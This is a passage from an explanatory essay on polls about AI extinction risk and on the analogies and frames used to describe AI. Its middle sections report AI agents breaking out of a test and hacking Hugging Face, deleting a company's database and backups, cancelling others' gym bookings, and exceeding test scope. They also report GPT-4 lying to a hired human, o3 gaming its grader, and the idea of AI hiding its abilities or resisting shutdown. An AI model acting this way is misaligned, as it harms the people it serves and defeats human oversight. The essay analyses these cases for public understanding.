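The order of the threats also depends on how researchers group the answers. Climate change came first in the British survey as a single category, but Elsey and Moss had counted nuclear and similar weapons separately from war in general. When they combined the two, war and weapons moved ahead, with 75% of people mentioning at least one of them, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems combined.

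In another British question, YouGov used much broader categories, and 51% of people said an environmental cause was the most likely. That category grouped asteroids with climate change, which people are causing. The "technological" category included both nuclear weapons and AI, so the answers can't be used to tell whether people thought humans or AI were the greater danger.

### What it means to be concerned

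People express much more concern about AI when they rate each threat separately instead of choosing among them. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change, but it was far closer to the top than in any poll that made people choose.

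Nearly every threat gets a higher figure when people rate each one separately, because they don't have to choose between them. In the same poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine threats. When Americans could pick no more than three threats in 2025, only 2% picked aliens. The 46% for AI is therefore hard to interpret without the figures for other threats, which most polls about AI don't include.

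The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might use it to mean that an event is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. In the YouGov poll, for example, 62% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers would welcome it. To measure worry separately, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about any harmful effects of AI. About 72% worried only a little or not at all.

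Naming a danger also seems to increase concern about it. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any causes, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned. Minutes later, 66% of the same people expressed concern about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story feels more believable than a vague one even though the extra details can't make it more probable.

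Something similar may have happened in early 2026, when YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one. Only 41% were concerned. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so if attitudes to them had not changed much since 2023, the figure should have been at least 66%. The survey also asked about smartphones, television and social media, so many people may have had those in mind.

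Some changes of wording make no difference. YouGov had first asked about AI and extinction in a larger poll of 20,810 people, straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this had frightened people into saying they were concerned. YouGov therefore moved that question to later in the new poll, added eight other threats, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The share who said they were concerned was 46% in both polls.

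YouGov also tested three versions of a question about pausing some AI development for six months. One gave no arguments, one mentioned the fears of technology leaders, and one added their critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%. People hardly responded to the arguments, at least in these short forms. (Controlled experiments on longer messages and analogies are a separate body of evidence.)

How a poll describes AI itself may have more effect. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and got 48%. Its researchers suspect that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines. But Rethink Priorities also offered more possible answers, and it is hard to tell which change made the difference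 without testing each one separately.

### Asking for a probability

Asking for the likelihood of extinction removes some of the ambiguity, but the answers then depend on the deadline. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity at some point. From a poll the same month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten. "Somewhat" and "moderately" may mean different things to people, so the deadline may not explain the whole drop. Still, someone who expects AI to destroy humanity centuries from now would call extinction likely if the question had no deadline, but not if it asked about the next ten years.

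The public's numerical estimates are hard to take at face value. Elsey and Moss cite another American survey by Rethink Priorities, in which the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%. That is five times the median that AI experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Yet the most common answer was about 1%, so a large group thought the risk was very small, which the median doesn't show.

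The 15% is also hard to reconcile with AI's low place in the rankings. People who believed that AI had about a one-in-seven chance of killing everyone this century, and still ranked nuclear war and climate change well above it, would have to think extinction from some cause close to certain, and few people do. A percentage from someone who has never thought about the question more likely expresses vague unease, and rankings are probably a better guide to which danger they take most seriously.

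### The effect of the news

In January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction, and 42% picked climate change. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and YouGov reported that the figure for nuclear war rose to 61%, while the figures for other threats hardly changed. An invasion by a nuclear power is a good reason to think nuclear war is more likely, but it doesn't make a nuclear war more likely to kill everyone. The public seems to have reacted to the higher chance of war, though the question was about extinction.

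AI's jump from 7% to 17% in Britain came after the release of ChatGPT, and YouGov published the figure just after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning. In the United States, concern about AI ending the human race then fell from 46% in April 2023 to 39% in YouGov's 2024 poll and 36% by that December. It was 37% in March 2025 and rose again later that year. AI systems became much more capable while concern was falling. People may have been reacting to the headlines rather than to the technology, or they may have grown less afraid of chatbots as they got used to them.

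YouGov's 37% from March 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 don't show that fear of extinction doubled, because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with. When YouGov asked a similarly loose question in Britain in December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, 75% already said AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The September warnings probably did raise concern, but the 73% is not good evidence of how much. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found concern rising in Britain too.

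### People using AI, or AI on its own?

Quinnipiac also asked Americans which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. This question most closely matches the dispute between people who fear misuse and people who fear loss of control. People using AI concerned 52% of respondents more, while 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

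Hiltzik and Franzen could reasonably point to this result as a sign that most Americans share their priorities. It is much weaker evidence of what Americans think about extinction, because "harm to humanity" could include fraud, fake videos, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, all of which people are already using AI for. Somebody who expected criminals to do a great deal of damage with AI every year, and a rogue superintelligence to kill everyone in 2050, might choose either answer.

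A forced choice also does not show how many people fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days before the Quinnipiac results, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. If that is right, many of the 52% must also worry about autonomous AI, and the 33% are only those who worry about it more.

Public First's poll shows how much a total can depend on which answers are counted. About 17% of Americans thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Newspapers could report a majority because the three groups add up to 63%. Without the people who chose "moderate", the total would be 37%. "Moderate" could also mean a 2% risk worth taking seriously to one person and an even chance to another.

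The same poll tested whether Americans see the warnings as advertising. About half thought the AI leaders who say their technology could kill everyone really believe it, and 26% thought they say it to make their products seem more powerful. Even so, 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 45% of American conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the share of liberals had risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

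The size of the political gap depends on the question. It is 17 points in the YouGov figures and ten in Public First's poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. It is 24 points in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". That question covered every kind of risk, including unemployment, and the figures leave out people who thought the risks only somewhat serious. Pollsters also group people differently, by ideology, party or past vote, so each gap measures something slightly different.

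One explanation is that people follow their party's leaders. Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction, while most of the members of Congress who called for action in September were Democrats. Another is that conservatives distrust the people giving the warnings. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both explanations could be true, and the polls can't separate them.

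### Likely, but not a priority

In the survey that The Argument published in June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI. Going by these rounded figures, about 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI, hardly more than among voters in general.

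These voters can care about AI and still put the cost of living and healthcare above it, so the magazine's headline that they "don't care" goes too far. The question also had no deadline, so some of the 27% may have been thinking of a distant future. The magazine's analyst, Lakshya Jain, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then shift quickly. He compared it with abortion, where polls understated how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

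But it's also possible that many of the 27% don't believe it the way they believe their rent will go up. Someone who really expected everyone to die would have an unusually strong reason to put that first. People can tell a pollster that extinction is likely without any consequences for themselves, and they often agree with statements they have never acted on or even thought about. Voters took part before hearing from Coxon or Hubinger, so the 6% may have risen since.

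Support for regulation depends much less on such beliefs. Engagious found that people backed all six AI policies it tested, including a compulsory "kill switch" and stronger controls on chip exports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. That is more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival, so some supporters of the standards must have had other reasons.

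## Analogies and frames, and what experiments show about them

Few people who answer polls about AI and extinction have studied either subject. Most reason from things they know better, and writers on every side compare AI to a bomb, a gun, a cleverer species, a monster, or the latest invention to cause alarm in the press. Each comparison suggests someone to blame and something to do. A person who pictures a bomb will think of governments and treaties, while one who pictures a monster may think of the scientist who made it.

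A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some causes, culprits and remedies stand out more than others. An analogy is one kind of frame, and a single word can be another, as "rogue" was in 2026. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in his review *AI Is Like…* (2023). He described cases where the choice of analogy had influenced internet regulation, and warned lawmakers against adopting an analogy without examining it.

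An analogy can be apt in one respect and wrong in another. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) calls human learning a good metaphor for how AI systems learn. If the metaphor holds, AI systems should learn much better when they start with easy material and move on to harder material, as children do, but the writer had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this.

### The bomb and the gun

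In 2023, the Center for AI Safety issued a warning that placed AI alongside nuclear war, and within months Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, observe that people who rank AI with the nuclear threat use the ranking to call for urgent political action.

If AI is like the nuclear bomb, the culprits are the governments that build it and the leaders who might use it. The remedies are treaties, inspections and control of scarce materials. MIRI's plan would track specialised AI chips much as inspectors track enriched uranium. The comparison fits the rivalry between the United States and China, and the small number of companies that can build the most advanced systems.

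The nuclear weapons analogy fits loss of control badly. A warhead doesn't act on its own or behave differently under inspection, as an AI system might. Governments could also lock away nuclear weapons without depriving the public of anything, whereas a billion people use AI at work. And a thief can copy a stolen AI model, which isn't possible with a bomb.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to blaming AI for what a weapon would do. If an AI set off nuclear missiles, or helped someone design a virus, the direct hazard would be the missiles or the virus. He finds it odd that such warnings make people worry about AI instead of disarmament and research on epidemics. He uses a standard formula:

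R = H × E × V

Risk is the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. People can therefore reduce the risk from an AI-designed virus by improving public health, which lowers vulnerability, even if they do nothing about AI. Benthall adds that if a virus deadly enough to kill everyone is possible, someone might still invent it later without AI.

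This is a good argument for better defences, but the delay could matter a great deal. If a virus arrived 50 years later, medicine would have had 50 more years to improve. AI might also give the necessary skills to thousands of times as many people, in which case most of the danger would be due to AI under the but-for test. Benthall's argument is weaker for an AI that plans and adapts, because such an AI could look for vulnerabilities that people had left.

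The gun analogy comes from an old slogan of American opponents of gun control, "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Franzen takes much the same view of AI. By this reasoning, whoever pulls the trigger is to blame, and the obvious remedy is to catch or deter dangerous people. Someone can accept this and still want strict controls, because murderers would kill fewer people if guns were harder to get. The slogan is about who is to blame, not how many deaths the tool adds.

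The gun analogy suits a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a germ. It breaks down when an AI system chooses its own way of doing a job, which a gun cannot do. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Raghavan and Schneier prefer to compare AI with the genies of old stories, who grant a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

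The genie analogy fits the gym booking better, since the system chose how to carry out a purpose that a person had given it. On this analogy, part of the blame falls on careless wishing. But the analogy applies only if someone made a wish, and in the experiments on OpenAI's model o3, training seems to have produced an aim, pleasing the grader, that nobody had asked for.

### Gorillas and chickens

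People who fear loss of control often compare humanity with a less intelligent animal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes of the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Hinton made a similar point on the BBC in September 2026, suggesting that anyone who wanted to know what it was like not to be the "apex intelligence" should "go ask a chicken".

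In the gorilla comparison, AI is an actor in its own right, and the remedy is either to avoid creating something superior to us or to make sure it cares about us. The comparison explains well why malice isn't necessary. People wanted the forest for timber and farmland, and mostly didn't hate the gorillas.

But gorillas did not build people, and they had no chance to choose our training, test thousands of copies of us or switch us off when we misbehaved. Chickens cannot cut off a farmer's electricity either, but humans might be able to cut off an AI system's. Benthall thinks anyone who takes the danger seriously should study what such a system would depend on, including its supplies of energy and parts, whether humans could sabotage them, and who would pay its running costs.

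The animals in these examples also survived. Gorillas are endangered, and there are more than 20 billion chickens because people find them useful. If AI treated us as we treat chickens, the result would be an existential catastrophe, but not extinction. Benthall likewise wrote that Hinton's comparison had moved from extinction to a different kind of loss. The dodo would be a better example for someone who expects AI to kill everyone. Sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius unintentionally wiped it out within a century.

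Bareis and colleagues traced the rivalry between humans and machines through the academic literature. They began with 188 papers on AI and existential risk, published up to September 2024, and read 81 closely. Many of those papers compared AI with people, using Alan Turing's imitation game or contests such as chess. Others defined dangerous AI by its inner life, and one of these predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the literature was full of speculation and human-like descriptions of machines, and contained too little about the companies and infrastructure on which AI depends.

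Their criticism is fair if a paper's argument depends on machines becoming conscious. It doesn't affect the argument from instrumental goals, which requires an AI to plan but not to be conscious or fear death.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the species comparison. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), she argues that language models are "cultural technologies" rather than individual agents, and that they help people use what others have learned, as writing, print and libraries do. If she is right, people are responsible for the harm and for remedying it, as they were with the printing press. Her comparison describes well where a chatbot's knowledge comes from. It is less helpful with AI agents, which can take actions that a library cannot, such as breaking into another computer system to look for answers.

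Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi start from a similar idea but allow for AI that acts. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) explains that they compare AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great's conquests, except that AI also contains a vast amount of practical knowledge and can act out its own story in the world. On this view, AI would not be a new species, but it could still do harm, as Alexander's conquests did.

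### Frankenstein's creature and the Terminator

The American vice-president, JD Vance, invoked Frankenstein in mid-September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reported that he had criticised AI developers for demanding global governance while continuing to build advanced systems. Andersen's *Bygger ni Frankenstein* (2026) reported that he dismissed calls for regulation and said that people building "Frankenstein" had to press the stop button themselves if the work became dangerous. At the same time, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was calling for common standards and ways to catch risks before they became hard to manage.

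Vance's version puts the blame entirely on the makers, and so does much of Mary Shelley's novel. Frankenstein, the scientist, abandons his creature, which then turns to murder. Shelley also included the remedy that Vance recommends. Frankenstein agrees to make a second creature, but he fears that the pair will have children who threaten the human species, and he tears it apart before it is finished.

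Frankenstein could prevent a second creature by stopping because nobody else knew how to make one. If one AI company stops, its competitors can continue, which is why Altman and Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown rather than pausing on their own. The analogy therefore supports Vance's view of who is responsible, but offers little support for his view that governments can leave it to the companies to stop. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Alex Galbraith (2026) read the remark as electoral positioning and called it a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans might copy.

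In other stories, the machine itself is the enemy. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers kill every human but one. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then sends armed robots after the survivors. Elon Musk used an older image in 2014, when he said that developing AI risked "summoning a demon". Even Franzen's article on why he isn't worried about AI killing us ran in VentureBeat with an AI-generated image of a robot staring at knives.

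In the second Terminator film, Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off, which is roughly what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. But the films are misleading when they then show a long war between visible robots and humans who can win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to hide its abilities until resistance is hopeless. Viewers who think the danger is angry robots may feel reassured because they don't see any.

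A danger's resemblance to science fiction is weak evidence either way about whether it is real, though critics sometimes dismiss the fear of AI on those grounds. H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, three decades before Hiroshima. Whether AI is dangerous depends on the machines themselves, although fiction may help explain why people find the danger easy to imagine.

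### The latest moral panic

In *Existential Risk?* (June 2023), the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He endorsed the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the danger. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever, that recorded sound would harm babies and that the car, the "devil wagon", would destroy the world. Vance has likened the furore over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to Covid, according to Ведомости's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2 October 2026).

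On this view, the people who spread the alarm are to blame, and the remedy is to calm down. The view has some support, since public concern about AI does follow the headlines, and Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of safety fears every year since 2023.

A list of foolish fears is a biased sample, however, because whoever compiled it already knew which fears had proved foolish. People also warned about asbestos and leaded petrol, and they were right. A fair test would count how many of all the serious warnings about new technologies came true. Ng himself noticed that, unlike earlier scares, this one had the support of prominent scientists, and he said he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagreed with him.

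The comparison with Covid is also odd because the virus was real and killed millions of people. Vance was objecting to what governments did about the pandemic, and governments can overreact to a real danger.

Some critics think that alarm about AI helps the companies it is aimed at. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that protesting against "AI" as if it were a single agent reinforces corporate hype and power, because the term has no coherent meaning. Emily Bender (2026), a linguist, lists some of what it covers, including chess programs, which few people expect to cause human extinction, and programs that predict the shape of proteins, translate speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces.

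This is a reason to be more specific, as Newport has tried to be. According to Benthall, Newport sees the main danger in "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents", meaning programs built on language models that work for a long time, with dangerous tools and nobody watching. Benthall still wanted to know how long and how dangerous. But pointing out that "AI" also covers translation software doesn't answer someone who has named the systems they fear.

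### One break-in, told two ways

Everyone agrees that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but people tell two very different stories about it.

In one framing, the agents had gone rogue. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) asked whether we had lost control and told readers that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, quotes the reporter Sam Schechner, who called the episode one of the first real cases of a loss of control that safety researchers had long feared. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further, describing three successive "AI civilisations" whose members cooperated, sacrificed themselves and rose again. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) told executives that this is called anthropomorphism, giving human traits such as intent or desire to something that isn't human.

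In the other story, people failed to build a safe test. The AI Now Institute's Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomy suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, also says OpenAI encouraged the portrayal of the AI as human-like. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom quotes the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, who pointed out that humans had designed a test that rewarded reaching an objective and had deliberately relaxed some security controls. Parmy Olson (2026) argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that even calling a commercial AI company a "lab" is misleading, since it makes the company sound neutral.

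Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist whom Hiltzik quoted, has criticised the language of AI for years. In an article in *Science*, summarised in NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language*, she discussed how terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network" invite people to think of AI as a mind. She applied the criticism to the hacking incidents in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. To describe this as going rogue, in her view, risks hiding the human decisions that made it possible. The more immediate danger, she thinks, is people giving capable agents the tools and access to do harm. (The magazine printed her objection under a headline with "rogue" in it.)

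Mitchell was commenting on a series of incidents, and the latest gives some evidence about which story is better. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested seven models in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In ten runs it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safety filters, some of its instructions contained mistakes, and it had no system for monitoring the tests live. These conditions support Mitchell's account, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended, which is hard to describe as simply doing what they were asked.

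Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses this second fact. He notes that agents from several developers have repeatedly used methods their operators had not authorised, even though the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. Better tests would end the behaviour if careless testing were its only cause, but if Hobbhahn is right, they would only keep it away from the public.

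A reader can accept most of both stories, as with Hiltzik's and Marks's accounts. "Rogue" is a poor word for an agent that is still working on its assigned task, because it suggests a loyal servant who has changed sides, and "tool" is a poor word for something that picks an unauthorised method when an authorised one would do. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a position between the security experts and the AI safety community. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) is subtitled "But they still pose risks."

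The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, hired a human online to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out, and lied about being a robot. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls his account "wildly misleading". The model did write the lie itself, but researchers were running a test and had helped it along the way. Harari's version leaves out the researchers, which makes it sound as if the model acted on its own.

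### Do the words change what people think?

Many commentators are sure that such language does harm. Sinha argues that it distorts understanding, misdirects public concern and derails policy. Eoin Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, thinks "rogue" lets companies escape responsibility, and Kamal Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, worries that metaphors meant to improve understanding may be adding to the problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) advises reporters on how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend sentences in which people, rather than systems, act. These claims are about how language affects readers, but none of these writers tested them on readers in those pieces.

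In the best-known experiment on metaphors, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave nearly 500 volunteers a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions. When asked what the city should do, about seven in ten of the "beast" readers proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with just over half of the "virus" readers. This difference was larger than the one between Republicans and Democrats in the sample. Only about 3% thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

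In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen and two colleagues tried to reproduce the result. They ran four experiments and added a version of the report with no metaphor. In some of the experiments, they also asked participants for their opinions before the reading. The metaphor made no difference. Reading the report made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study. With updated materials, they again found an effect.

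So a metaphor can probably sway some people on some questions, but the effect is fragile enough for careful researchers to miss it. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) cites the 2011 experiment for metaphor's "enormous, often unnoticed, power", a much stronger claim than these results support. The crime studies also concern a subject on which nearly everyone already has opinions. People know less about AI, which might make them easier to sway, or might mean that a single metaphor tells them too little to affect their views.

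Experiments on AI itself have had mixed results. Ziv Epstein and colleagues, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), studied reactions to a portrait that people had made with an AI system and sold at auction for $432,000. Describing the system as an agent rather than a tool changed how volunteers divided responsibility and credit among those involved. This is fairly direct evidence for Higgins's worry that words can shift responsibility, although the case involved no crime or injury.

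Inie and Bender's earlier research offers less support for their advice. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), they and two colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, using human-like wording for some people and plain wording for others. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust the products. The kind of product seemed to matter more, and the results varied with age. Trust in a product differs from blame for a disaster, so the wording could still affect blame. But the study gives reason not to assume that human-like language has a large effect just because that seems plausible.

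Carro and Lagnado's bank-theft experiments come closer to the dispute between misuse and loss of control. Volunteers gave much of the blame to whoever had chosen to steal. However, Carro and Lagnado varied what the person and the AI did, not the wording used to describe the same act. Their results suggest that people respond sensibly to the facts of a case, but don't show how people would respond if one newspaper called the AI "rogue" and another called it "badly tested".

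### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In his 2023 letter, Ng also passed on a complaint that critics have made ever since, that talk of AI doom distracts from other problems. He reasoned that regulators who spend time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons have less time to work on privacy, transparency or competition law, which would be less convenient for technology companies. Bender called AI doomsaying a distraction from real harms such as discrimination, surveillance and data theft, and the journalist Matteo Wong, writing in *The Atlantic*, called it a "decoy".

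Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint on the public in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis later. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. If the complaint were right, reading about catastrophe should have made people less concerned about present harms.

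The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. In every case, people were much more worried about the present harms. Becoming more concerned about one danger doesn't seem to make people less concerned about another.

The experiments are large and well designed, but they can't settle every version of the complaint about distraction. A headline takes seconds to read, and the researchers measured what people said soon afterwards rather than what they did over the following years. Legislators' time, newspaper pages and research grants are limited, so Ng's version could be true even if the public can worry about two things at once. California's bills on deepfakes are some evidence against his version, but one state's record isn't enough to rule it out.

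### Articles, talks and changed minds

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested whether news coverage makes people think of AI as a threat. In 2023 it asked American and Dutch volunteers to name likely causes of extinction, showed them an article or video about the danger from AI, and asked again. More people named AI the second time. Some may have changed their minds, but people recall a danger more easily when they have just heard about it, so a rise measured soon afterwards is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

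*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University before and after it heard the argument at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One objection was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

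About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages using the middle of each range. The average rose from 50.5% in the first survey to 56.9% in the second. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

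| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Estimates tended to rise more among people who said they had known less. All the groups started from about the same level, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the experts. The experts' estimates fell, but that fall comes from only two people and could easily be chance.

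Newcomers may be easier to persuade because the arguments are new to them, or because they don't yet know the replies. It is harder to tell because Kestin and Soares surveyed people about their familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just heard a striking argument might have decided that they had known very little before.

This audience had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book about human extinction. Its median estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. No comparison group heard a different talk or no talk, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in a room with a speaker who plainly hoped for higher estimates. Soares is also one of the two people who wrote up the results. The rise is too consistent to be chance, but it is modest, and nobody checked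 whether it lasted.

After an hour of discussion, the share of the audience who agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates, including many who had not changed them. The discussion seems to have made the audience surer of its views without giving it new evidence about what AI systems do.

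Because the event combined many arguments and comparisons, the survey can't show which of them had an effect. The question was only about AI, so someone could have raised their estimate for AI and still thought nuclear war more likely to kill everyone. One person could also have pictured a superintelligence escaping control while another pictured a dictator using it.

None of these experiments gave people the same facts under rival analogies and then asked whether humans or AI were more likely to cause human extinction. Thibodeau and Boroditsky varied a metaphor, but for crime. Hoes and Gilardi varied stories about AI, but compared extinction with present harms. The Observatory asked about several causes of extinction but did not compare different descriptions of AI. The belief that calling AI a weapon, a species or a monster decides which threat people fear most is therefore still a guess.
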